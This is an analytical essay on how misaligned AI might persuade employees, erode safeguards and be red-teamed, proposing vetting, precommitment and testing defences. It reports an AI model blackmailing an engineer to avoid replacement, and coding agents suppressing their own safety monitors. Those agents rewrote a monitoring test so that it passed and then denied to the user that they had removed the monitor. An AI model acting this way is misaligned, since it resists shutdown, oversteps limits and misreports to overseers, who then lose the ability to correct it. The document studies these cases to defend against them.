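A human recruiter has to find a target, arrange meetings and usually offer something in return, all of which can leave traces that vetting looks for. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI companies examine employees' finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, substance use, work record and behaviour on social media. An AI doesn't need to arrange meetings with someone who already talks to it all day as part of their job.

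*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) divides the ways an AI might recruit an employee into three groups. The AI could change the person's incentives through bribes or threats, persuade them with arguments, or deceive them about the facts.

Unexplained money or sudden stress may still reveal that an employee has been bribed or threatened. Threats are a realistic concern. When Claude Opus 4 faced replacement in simulated scenarios, it tried to blackmail an engineer 84 per cent of the time. The best protection is to offer staff help, because an employee who can admit to an embarrassing secret without losing their job is much harder to blackmail.

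Persuasion is different because employees could become advocates for an AI "entirely in good-faith", as Dassanayake and colleagues put it, for example after coming to believe that it deserves moral consideration and that its restrictions are wrong. Such a person may have no grievance, no debts and an excellent record. Some nuclear posts require a counterintelligence evaluation that can include a lie-detector test, but a persuaded insider could truthfully deny intending any harm.

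eCFR lists 13 kinds of behaviour or condition that a nuclear supervisor must report. Most concern illness, drugs, alcohol, money, crime or loss of emotional control. Perhaps three would apply to a persuaded insider: deceitful behaviour, breaches of security procedures, and a catch-all for unusual conduct. CISA advises managers to act when someone has the interest, motive and ability to attempt something disruptive or destructive. A persuaded insider has the ability, but thinks of the act as helpful.

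Vetting before hiring also comes too early. Martin and Mercer (2025) report in *I'm Sorry Dave* that most known human insiders turned after joining their organisation. (Martin is a former head of the British government's protective-security agency.) If the company's own AI turns an employee, this will almost always happen after the employee has joined, so a background check before hiring would find no sign of it.

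An official US definition quoted in Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* already covers insiders who act "wittingly or unwittingly", which includes people who do harm without knowing it. The risk that an AI might influence employees is easy to overlook. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a comparison between British insider-risk guidance and a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. The safety case had left this risk out. Thiergart and colleagues recognise misaligned AI as a form of insider threat but have left measures specific to it for a later draft.

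CISA revised its main insider threat guide on 9 September 2026 and added material on AI used to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that the guide still doesn't cover the risk from an organisation's own AI systems.

### Signs that would fit

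A programme to detect staff whom an AI has persuaded would have to watch for different behaviour. The table lists five possible signs. Nobody has tested whether any of them predicts that a person will help an AI do harm, so the last column gives the nearest evidence.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asks for exceptions or wider access for the AI | The limits really do obstruct the work | Human insiders typically acquire extra access, according to Martin and Mercer |
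| Deletes conversations with the AI or moves them to a private account | Privacy or convenience | Deceit and security breaches are already reportable in the nuclear programme |
| Passes on the AI's requests as their own | Many people draft messages with AI | None |
| Stops asking colleagues for second opinions | The AI's answers are good | In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, some chatbot users became less comfortable asking other people for advice |
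| Becomes upset when the AI is reset or replaced | Ordinary attachment to a familiar tool | Several studies found attachment, but none linked it to harmful acts |

The first sign has the best support, although that support comes from cases where people wanted the access for themselves. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI might persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming it can't do its job otherwise. That claim will often be true, so a single request is weak evidence. The last sign is the weakest, and a company that acted on it would mostly punish people for their feelings.

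Staff who help an AI in good faith are also easier to question than spies, because they think they have done nothing wrong and may answer truthfully. The hospital with the invoice agent could ask its payments staff every month whether an AI has asked them to do anything outside the normal procedure. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend anonymous feedback and individual interviews because an AI might shift a whole team's attitudes so gradually that no single conversation looks wrong.

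The hospital could also require staff to declare any request that began with an AI. Investigators could then find undeclared ones by comparing requests with the AI's logs, without judging anybody's beliefs. If five clerks in three departments all asked for the same exception after talking to the same agent, the hospital could investigate the agent first, without accusing any of the clerks. Hiding a conversation would deserve a quicker response than any other sign, because it suggests that the employee knows others would object or that the AI has asked them to keep quiet.

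### Executives and the exceptions they approve

An executive whom an AI has persuaded can approve an exception alone, while a clerk would need somebody else to approve it. Executives are also harder to check. In the nuclear programme, supervisors review each person every year, but a chief executive usually answers only to a board. Junior staff who notice an executive behaving oddly would have to report the person who controls their careers.

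Lists of sensitive posts can miss senior people. Thiergart and colleagues set each post's level by its access to models and critical systems, so a chief executive who never logs in to a server might get a low level. The list should therefore include everyone who can order or approve an exception, regardless of their own access.

Senior people already receive exceptions for ordinary reasons. SecureWorld mentions that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. An AI trying to obtain such documents would benefit from the same kind of exception, though this incident was not an AI attack.

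*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that laboratory security must be "robust to even the most senior insiders". Forethought mainly worries about leaders who use AI to seize power for themselves, for example by secretly training it to be loyal to them. But its proposals would also restrain a well-meaning executive whom an AI had convinced to bypass a safety check.

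Forethought recommends putting different teams in charge of different stages of a model's development, so that nobody controls the whole process, and having several people review all the code. Staff should also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters its weights, and keep copies in several safe places. Regular comparisons would then reveal a secret change even if the chief executive had ordered it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly calls for "zero-trust" control of access to training systems, "including for executives". Under zero trust, the system checks every request, whatever the requester's rank.

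These measures slow down work, and Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them. It has more confidence in safeguards that no leader can remove alone, such as government oversight. A board could add a simple one by requiring a monthly list of every exception that executives approved, noting whether an AI helped argue for it. Someone the executives can't dismiss should compile the list. The board also needs to decide in advance who may suspend the chief executive's access, since few employees would dare do so on their own authority.

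### What laboratories do, and whether it works

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI companies, advises developers to run insider-threat detection programmes. The head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic both contributed to Thiergart and colleagues' draft, though they don't necessarily endorse it. These recommendations don't show what any particular company does.

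*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies report how they check people in high-risk roles and every case in which staff ignored security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm. Reporting these cases is especially useful here because they would include insiders whom an AI had persuaded. It also warns that "even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate this risk".

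The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* places leading laboratories at roughly the third of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. Security at that level is meant to stop cybercriminals and insiders, but not the most capable states. The post also says that an unauthorised group reportedly used an outside contractor's access to get into Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026.

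There is little evidence that insider-threat programmes work, even against human recruiters. The US government has about four million people with security clearances. A speaker in the fireside chat *Control & Computer Security* was asked whether the government is good at managing the risk they pose, and replied, "I don't think anybody actually knows the answer." Martin and Mercer call the evidence base "flimsy" and note that specialists still cannot reliably predict who will become an insider. Traits such as narcissism are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

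Disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues are the best-supported warning signs of insider crime, but they are of little help against an AI, because an insider it has persuaded may be cheerful and get on well with everyone. Official US guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, cites "compelling evidence" that these signs often precede some types of insider crime.

Success is also hard to measure because harmful insiders are rare. Suppose a programme halves their number from two to one a year for every 10,000 staff. A laboratory with 5,000 staff would then have one case every two years instead of one every year. Researchers comparing one such laboratory with the programme and one without it would need nearly 50 years of records for a good chance of telling the difference from luck. This estimate assumes that every case is discovered, but the most careful insiders may never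 be found.

Some staff safeguards are worth having even if no AI ever attempts a takeover. SecureWorld cites industry research in which 77 per cent of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months, and one security chief it quotes blames mostly routine carelessness, such as sending a file to the wrong address. Listing sensitive posts and removing access that people don't need would reduce such losses, so these steps are close to strictly no-regret. Intensive vetting is not, because RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* associates it with the highest levels of protection, which involve major organisational trade-offs. Vetting is also designed to find weaknesses that a persuaded insider may not have.

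### False accusations and silence

Screening staff for dangerous traits would mostly catch innocent people. According to an old NRC assessment, *Task IA3 Operating Personnel Licensing and Requalification*, psychological screening in the US nuclear industry identified 2 to 3 per cent of white-collar workers and 7 to 10 per cent of blue-collar workers as unstable. Those figures don't show how many of them were dangerous. The gap between the two groups may reflect the test, or the people who interpreted it, as much as the workers.

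Suppose an AI has persuaded two of a laboratory's 2,000 staff, and a screen flags 3 per cent of the staff. Even if the screen catches both, 58 of the 60 people it flags are innocent. If every innocent employee had an independent 3 per cent chance of being flagged each year, about one in four would come under suspicion within ten years. The share would be lower if the screen kept flagging the same people, but they would then come under suspicion repeatedly.

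Suspicion can also fall on whole groups. A 2026 presidential memorandum listed personnel vetting among the kinds of help the US government could offer AI companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes industry fears of a crackdown on foreign staff, after reports that officials had suggested barring them from the most advanced models. Such a bar might help against foreign spies, but a person's nationality doesn't indicate whether an AI could persuade them.

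The programme would do its most serious harm by suppressing dissent. An employee who keeps complaining that a model is unsafe may look disgruntled and quarrel with colleagues, which are standard warning signs. A persuaded executive could use the programme to get rid of that employee, much as the finance ministry's AI adviser recommended moving two sceptical officials. The danger grows if AI helps to run the programme. An AI should never assess the people who oversee it or read their files, though Martin and Mercer see promise in using AI to vet staff and detect unusual behaviour.

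A company can reduce these harms by opening a case only when someone has taken a specific action, such as hiding a conversation or evading a control, and never because of an opinion. That rule has to protect people who argue for giving an AI more freedom as well as those who want it shut down. Forethought recommends giving whistleblowers secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. Reports should go to someone outside management, and the staff who run the insider-threat programme shouldn't be able to see who made them.

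Heavy monitoring could also drive staff to use AI on private accounts that the company can't see. The head of the security firm Hoxhunt told SecureWorld that "fear-based monitoring" and punitive annual training had failed to change behaviour. His company sells an alternative, so he isn't neutral, but a programme that depends on staff reporting their own doubts does need their trust.

### People outside the programme

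An organisation can check its employees and, as the nuclear programme does, its contractors' employees, but it has no authority to check customers, suppliers or former staff. In AISI's July test, the agent tried to persuade the maintainers of an unrelated software project, and vetting staff at AISI could not have prepared them for this. An AI that talks to the public could also win over voters, investors or officials, who might then press the organisation to give the AI more freedom.

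Staff checks do little against an attack that needs no insider. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face without having to persuade anyone. In such a case, staff could help mainly by noticing the attack early and reporting it. They are more likely to report it if they have seen colleagues raise false alarms without being punished.

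## Keeping safeguards from being argued away

Staff who notice an attack early can rely on the organisation's other defences only if those are still switched on. People run every safeguard. They set the spending cap, maintain the network block, answer the monitor's alerts and decide who may approve exceptions. An AI that persuades the right person could therefore undo the defences against force as well as those against persuasion.

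Hacking can disable safeguards too, but a well-built network limits what an attacker can reach after one break-in. OpenAI designed its newer network controls so that compromising one workload does not automatically give an attacker access to the internet or to other internal networks. The authority to suspend safeguards needs similar limits, because a chief executive who has come to trust an AI might otherwise suspend every control with one email.

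### One decision against five safeguards

Suppose an organisation has five independent safeguards, each of which stops 90 per cent of attempts. The chance that an attempt gets past all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now add a 5 per cent chance that the AI talks someone into a single decision that removes all five:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05

The attempt now succeeds about 1 time in 20, 5,000 times as often as before. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event disables several protections that should have backed each other up.

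A sixth safeguard of the same quality would hardly reduce the risk, but halving the chance of the bad decision would halve it. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but the conclusion holds for much lower figures. Even at 1 in 1,000, the decision would account for 99 per cent of the risk.

The organisation could give each of the five safeguards a different owner, so that no one person can remove them all. If the AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of persuading each owner, each safeguard fails 14.5 per cent of the time from all causes, and all five fail together about 1 time in 16,000. Owners who hear the same argument won't be independent. If each owner has a 60 per cent chance of giving in once the previous one has, the AI persuades all five about 1 time in 150. That is still much less likely than the 1 in 20 chance of persuading a single person who owns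 all five.

It also helps if a safeguard takes physical work to undo. An administrator can change a firewall rule in a minute, but someone who wants to connect a computer that has no network hardware has to buy and install the part, which gives colleagues time to ask why.

### How safeguards disappear

An AI may argue against a safeguard openly, as the finance ministry's adviser did when it asked to act without sign-off in emergencies. It can do this using only true statements. If the sign-off rule delayed 12 urgent payments last month, the adviser only has to mention the delays often and rarely explain why the rule exists.

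A good record can also lead people to drop a safeguard, even if nobody argues against it. The minister stopped reading the original documents because the forecasts kept turning out right. But an agent that knows a clerk will check its payments has a reason to prepare honest ones, so its record under supervision is weak evidence of how it would behave unsupervised.

Commercial pressure wears safeguards down more gradually. Monitoring uses computing power, pauses delay products, and a manager who cuts a little of each may never make a decision that looks reckless. Some recent evidence counts against this worry. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after researchers raised concerns about deceptive behaviour, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails*. It had already paused some training that summer, and thezvi quotes its chief executive,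 Sam Altman, as saying that safety matters more than "any company's momentum". But these delays came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was under public pressure to be careful, so they don't show what it would do after two years without an incident.

Finally, an agent may weaken a safeguard itself because it reads a routine instruction as permission. OpenAI disclosed two such cases in October 2026.

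### OpenAI's monitoring cases

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first case to 3 October. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks from staff feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service, and a researcher had told it not to post there while it searched. Zorz (2026) gives the fullest account in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. When the monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour stalled, the agent at first concluded that the rule against posting did not cover safety alerts. A subagent, a helper the agent had started, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The main agent then reversed this conclusion and ordered the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received its findings.

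OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying part of a program from a reference version, and another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it handed the work to a subagent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, which the first agent and its subagent then took as permission to drop the monitor. They also replaced the automated test for monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent, so restoring it would have caused an error. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

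Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either agent. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

The agents may have pushed too hard to finish their tasks, which OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, or they may have had a specific tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation. It plans to compare matched test cases, rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activations. The explanation will matter for predicting what future models do, but the monitors were useless to staff either way.

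No one had to be persuaded in either case, because the agents never asked for permission. A rule about who must approve a change offers no protection if the agent can make the change itself. The closest thing to a second opinion was the subagent's warning, which the agent that had started the subagent could overrule. A rule can also weaken quickly when agents paraphrase it for each other. In the second case, "never" became "as appropriate" in a single hand-off.

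According to TechSpot, OpenAI does not require this monitoring when it evaluates models about as capable as GPT-6 Luna, because they are weaker. This exemption left another gap, since a stronger model could set up an evaluation wrongly and so use a bypass meant for Luna.

OpenAI has since instructed the program that reviews its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It is also working towards requiring a safety case for every category of workload, stating what monitoring it needs, and automatically terminating any workload that doesn't meet those requirements. The second change is more promising, because an agent that removed its monitor would end its own task. It will work only if the agents can't edit the safety cases or the program that enforces them.

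### Precommitment

An agent that can't change a safeguard itself has to get people to change it. Those people can protect themselves by precommitment, which means restricting their own later choices, as someone does by handing over the car keys before drinking. The table gives a rough judgement of how well four kinds of precommitment resist each kind of pressure on people.

| Remedy | Against the AI's arguments | Against a good record | Against commercial pressure |
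|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Good, if the AI can't keep arguing | Poor | Poor |
| Several independent consents | Good, if people see different evidence | Fair | Poor, if all of them gain from the change |
| Outside body that must agree | Good | Fair | Good |
| Evidence standard written beforehand | Good | Good | Fair |

**Waiting periods.** The hospital with the invoice agent could require people who approve removing a payment check to wait 30 days and then confirm their decision before the check is removed. Similarly, to protect them from pressure selling, shoppers in Britain and the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. To get a payment check removed, a persuader would have to keep people convinced for a month. Less than half of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions lasted that long, so some people would probably change their minds if the agent could not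 raise the subject again during the wait.

An AI that wants an exception to a safeguard could ask a month before it needs the answer or, if it is impatient, claim an emergency. Organisations should therefore expect pressure to come through claims of emergency. An emergency exception should be as narrow and short-lived as any other, and leave the other safeguards running.

If the payment check was a mistake, the hospital still has to keep it for 30 days. At £2,000 a day in late fees, that would cost £60,000. This may be a fair price for protection against manipulation, but a 30-day wait would be indefensible if a faulty check were delaying treatment. The hospital should therefore set the wait for each safeguard according to how much harm keeping that safeguard could cause.

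A change that tightens a safeguard should normally take effect at once. A persuader could exploit this by presenting the suspension of the one official who keeps objecting as a security measure. Removing an overseer should therefore count as loosening a safeguard, whatever the stated reason.

**Several independent consents.** An organisation can also require several people to agree before anyone removes a safeguard. The persuader then has to convince all of them or get some replaced. The table extends the earlier example of the clerk and the manager. It keeps the 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful request and, in the "linked" column, the 60 per cent chance that the next person follows. It also assumes that each person rightly approves a justified removal 80 per cent of the time.

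| Consents needed | Harmful removal approved, independent | Harmful removal approved, linked | Justified removal approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.3% | 33% |

Two people who judge independently are slightly safer than five who all respond to the same argument, and they approve about twice as many justified removals. An organisation should therefore give people different evidence before it requires more signatures. The last column is probably too pessimistic, since people also tend to agree about good proposals. Still, every extra required signature makes it harder to remove a safeguard that was a mistake.

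A regulator or an independent auditor could hold a veto over removing the most important safeguards. It has less to gain from a product launch than the company does, and an AI arguing for removal would have to convince people it doesn't work with every day. But the AI may have written the documents that the regulator or auditor receives, and may also be used to summarise them. The regulator or auditor should therefore be able to question staff and inspect records directly, using tools from a different supplier.

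Outsiders can get this kind of access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face break-in. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI could redact their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they noted. However, investigating an incident afterwards gives outsiders much less power than a veto beforehand, and six days is a short time in which to understand a large company's systems.

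An outside body may be slow to admit that a safeguard was a mistake, because it would get the blame for approving a harmful removal, while the company would pay for an unnecessary safeguard. A deadline for a written answer would help. If the body misses the deadline, the safeguard should stay in place. Otherwise, a persuader could get it removed just by delaying the reply.

**Evidence standards written beforehand.** Before the AI starts work, the people responsible for a safeguard can write down what evidence would justify removing it. OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. When the standard is fixed, an eloquent case for an exception can't replace a passing result, so anyone who wants the safeguard removed has to produce the evidence, fake it, or argue that the standard doesn't apply.

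A standard needs numbers and someone independent to measure them, because a persuader can reinterpret vague words, as happened with "as appropriate" in October. For example, the hospital could agree to drop a check on routine payments if an auditor examined 300 of them and found no faults. If 1 per cent of payments were faulty, the auditor would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. This approach is much less practical for rare faults than for common ones, because ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would require checking about 30,000 payments.

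A written standard gives the organisation an agreed way to remove a safeguard that is a mistake. If the standard itself is wrong, the organisation should change it only for future requests. Otherwise, the organisation could weaken the standard whenever an AI failed to meet it.

All four remedies depend on their own rules staying in place. An AI that can't persuade people to drop a safeguard might still persuade them to shorten the wait, appoint different approvers or redefine what counts as evidence. Changing any of these rules should therefore be at least as hard as removing the safeguard.

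An easier rule for an organisation to add is that an AI may not argue about its own limits. The hospital's invoice agent could report on a fixed form which payments a check had delayed and for how long. If someone wanted to hear the case for removing the check, an employee could make it. The hospital might lose some useful suggestions, because the agent may understand the problem better than anyone, but staff would still have the facts they need to notice a bad rule.

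### Can any arrangement hold?

Almost by definition, a skilled enough persuader can defeat any safeguard run by people. It could convince every approver and the regulator, then convince them all again after 30 days. Procedures can only raise the level of skill this takes.

A second approver and a waiting period could still help a great deal. In the example with five safeguards, suppose a second person with different evidence would approve the bad decision only 10 per cent of the time, and half of the remaining approvals would be withdrawn during a waiting period. The chance that one decision removes all five safeguards would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, although that decision would still be by far the weakest part of the defence. An organisation that expects an AI to be nearly irresistible as a persuader should keep it away from decision-makers altogether, or not run it.

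Sceptics reply that rivals and institutions would limit an AI adviser's influence, as they do with human experts, each of whom can reach only a few decision-makers. Developers may also train an AI not to campaign on the most sensitive questions, such as whether it is trustworthy.

This reply seems right as long as the rivals are separate, but it is much weaker if the minister, the regulator and the journalist all consult the same model. Their agreement would then look like independent confirmation when it could have come from one adviser. An AI could also influence a hundred small decisions about staff, budgets and reporting lines, each too minor to trigger a waiting period or reach a regulator. Reviewing all changes to oversight together, perhaps once a quarter, would give people a chance to see where the changes were leading.

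Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, opens its blog with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers", meaning written rules, can hold back "the encroaching spirit of power" (Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*). Madison thought they could not, so he wanted the American constitution to give each branch of government both the means and a motive to resist the others. For AI safeguards, the same reasoning favours giving the veto to people whose jobs or reputations depend on the safeguard working.

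### The dispute over ceding decisions

Some relaxation of safeguards will be justified. If an AI makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, the checks waste money and may cause deaths. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how far this reasoning applies.

Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic is that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once an AI is shown to prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to driving, which they say people should do less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Critics worry that handing over some decisions would gradually lead people to give up their free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads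 Meta's AI work, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected Axios's account of his views, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, explains that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or writing software. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want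 to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him.

Amodei, Altman and Wang sell competing products, and their public positions differ less than the argument suggests. All three say that AI should not run society. The distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but it misses the cases that matter most to a defender. OpenAI's two agents were only writing software, yet in doing so they reduced people's ability to supervise them. A better rule would require human approval for any task that can change the AI's own oversight, however routine the task looks.

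Microsoft has tried to write such priorities down. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct that aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, and it plans to use the code to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

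A written code of conduct needs technical enforcement, since one of OpenAI's agents removed its monitor despite an explicit instruction never to disable it. Any code that puts human control first must also specify what a model should do when people freely offer it more authority than is wise, especially if its own advice led to the offer.

### Telling a good reason from manipulation

A manipulative argument for relaxing a safeguard can feel as convincing as a justified one, so how convincing the argument feels is a poor test. A better test is to ask what the safeguard was for and whether the evidence would look different if the AI were misaligned.

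Suppose the finance ministry, before it starts using its AI adviser, thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the adviser is sound, a 10 per cent chance that it is careless, and a 10 per cent chance that it is misaligned but patient. A careless adviser would have a 90 per cent chance of making a visible mistake within two years. A patient, misaligned one would behave perfectly until it had more authority. After two years without a mistake, the chance that the adviser is sound has risen to 88 per cent, the chance that it is careless has fallen to about 1 per cent, and the chance that it is misaligned but patient has risen slightly to 11 per cent.

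The clean record is therefore a good reason to drop a check for careless errors, such as a second reading of the arithmetic, but not a safeguard against a deliberate plan, such as the rule that an official must sign emergency orders. To relax that rule, the ministry would need evidence that a model patiently hiding such a plan could not easily produce. Inspecting the model's internals might provide it. Behavioural tests help less, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends.

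Self-driving cars are a relatively easy case because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count, people can count them without relying on the car, and a city can take the cars off the road. An AI policy adviser in a ministry is a harder case. The results of its advice may take years to appear, it may have written the reports that assess them, and the officials who could replace it may have left.

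The ministry can make its case more like the cars'. It could relax a check in one office for three months, have outsiders measure the results, and restore the check automatically unless people decide to renew the trial. Officials would keep doing some of the work themselves so that they could take the rest back. Such a trial is safe only for powers that can't do lasting damage within three months, because an AI that needs just one unsupervised afternoon to do that damage could do it on the first day.

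## Testing people and systems in one exercise

An organisation can't be sure that a waiting period or a second approver would stop a persuasive AI until it tests them, which it can do by staging an attack on itself. Many organisations already test their computers this way and send their staff simulated phishing emails, but they usually run the two tests separately, so they can miss an attack that combines persuasion with hacking.

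### Why separate tests miss mixed attacks

Suppose the hospital hires technicians to test whether its invoice agent can pay an account that isn't on file. They report that it can't, because a person has to release every payment, but this assumes the person is honest and careful. In another test, the hospital sends its clerks false payment requests, and the clerks reject them because the bank details don't match the supplier's record. Their check works only if the record is accurate. An agent that talked someone in another department into changing the record would get past both defences, although each had passed its own test.

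Separate tests can also make the risk look too small. Suppose the agent can break into the payment system in 1 of 100 attempts without help, and staff grant 10 of 100 requests for extra access. Testers still don't know how often the agent would break in once it had that access. If it would succeed half the time, the mixed attack would work 5 per cent of the time (0.10 × 0.50), five times the rate in the technical test. To measure that 50 per cent success rate, testers have to continue the technical attack after a member of staff grants access.

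Governments have also tested AI agents in separate strands. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cyberattacks. In the fraud strand, the agents' tools only simulated actions such as sending money, which prevented accidents but made the test less realistic. Separate strands suited an exercise meant to improve testing methods, but they couldn't show whether an agent would use a successful fraud to break into a computer system.

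### How banks test both together

Banks already test people and systems together. In a threat-led test, hired testers called a red team imitate the attackers most likely to target an institution and try to reach its most important services. Britain's programme, CBEST, had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024). The security-testing body CREST says planners look for openings in people, processes and infrastructure, and prepare at least two attack scenarios.

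The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar method, TIBER-EU. An ordinary penetration test, in which testers look for ways into a computer system, often examines one system in isolation. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), such a test therefore doesn't show how a targeted attack on the whole organisation would unfold. EU law requires significant financial institutions to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, as A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains.

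In a TIBER-EU test, the red team has at least 12 weeks to attack live systems, and only a small control team inside the institution knows about it. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that it can try the next defence. Afterwards the red team and the defenders go through the attack together step by step. Since an ECB update in 2025, they must also explore what else could have happened.

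In the 13 assessments behind the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), testers exploited unpatched computers, overly broad permissions and poorly tuned alarms. They also exploited staff who fell for deceptive messages or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little to check people's identities. These weaknesses make each other worse, since a password left in a spreadsheet does far more damage if it opens every system. The Bank gives no figures for each weakness, so it's unclear how many attacks depended on both human and technical weaknesses.

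The most common scenarios were supply-chain attacks, social engineering and malicious insiders. A hospital would benefit from preparing for all three even if its AI never misbehaved.

The leg-up is probably the most useful idea to borrow, because it lets testers measure what happens after a safeguard fails. In a test of the finance ministry's AI adviser, for example, testers could assume the minister already trusts it and begin with the request for emergency powers, instead of spending two years earning that trust.

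Other parts of the method need changing. A bank's red team consists of people who can follow rules, whereas an AI agent might attack outsiders, as one did in AISI's July test. A three-year interval is also too long, because AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months.

### Designing an exercise for an AI agent

The hospital should first decide exactly what it wants to learn, such as whether the invoice agent could get £40,000 paid to an account that isn't on file, either directly or through somebody else. The testers can then divide the attack into stages and use a leg-up to get past each stage that holds. TIBER-EU has no pass mark, which makes sense here too, because managers who fear failing would be tempted to choose an easy test.

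The hospital running the exercise next needs its staff's consent. At UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation that ran a large trial of phishing training, employees knew that they would be sent fake emails from time to time, but not when. They were also assured that their results wouldn't affect their jobs. The hospital running the exercise could do the same, but an AI that argues with someone for weeks is more intrusive than one fake email, so staff should be able to opt out. The hospital should explain the exercise to them afterwards and report how many opted out, since those who did may differ from those who stayed in.

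TIBER-EU contracts are meant to forbid testers from threatening, bribing or blackmailing employees. The test plan also has to set ethical limits on deception and protect people's privacy. An AI exercise needs the same rules, so it can't measure how staff would respond to a real bribe or threat. Staff could talk through such a case in a meeting instead.

The agent should be isolated more strictly than in a bank's test. The hospital could run it in a sealed copy of the hospital's systems, with invented suppliers and no internet connection, while real clerks do their normal work outside. A tester would read each request the agent writes and put acceptable ones in the clerks' ordinary queue. The bank account in each request would belong to the hospital, and the payment system would block the payment whatever the clerk decided.

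Passing messages by hand would slow the agent down and remove some of what it writes, so the exercise would probably underestimate how persuasive the agent is. That seems a reasonable trade-off for keeping it away from real patients and suppliers. The copy also has to prevent the agent from escaping. SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI introduced in March 2026, measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox.

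Very few people should know the date and details of the exercise. At least one of them should be senior enough to stop staff from calling the police about a simulated theft. If the exercise covers exceptions that executives approve, those executives can't be in the group, so a board member might have to lead it. The group should keep its plans out of any email account or folder that an AI can read.

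Anyone on the control team should be able to stop the exercise immediately, without having to persuade anyone first. Before the exercise, the team should write down the conditions for stopping it, such as a delay to treatment, a distressed employee, a real security incident or an attempt by the agent to contact an outside address. Software should stop the exercise automatically in the last case, because people may not notice the attempt in time.

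The hospital then needs to measure more than whether the attack succeeded.

| Measure | How to count it | Possible cause of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the first forbidden step to the first alert or report that somebody acts on | No monitor covers that step, or nobody reads its alerts |
| Share of requests approved | Harmful requests approved, divided by harmful requests decided | Approvers rely on the agent's own account |
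| Reporting | Whether anyone reports the agent, and whether the report comes before the damage | Staff don't know whom to tell, or fear looking foolish |

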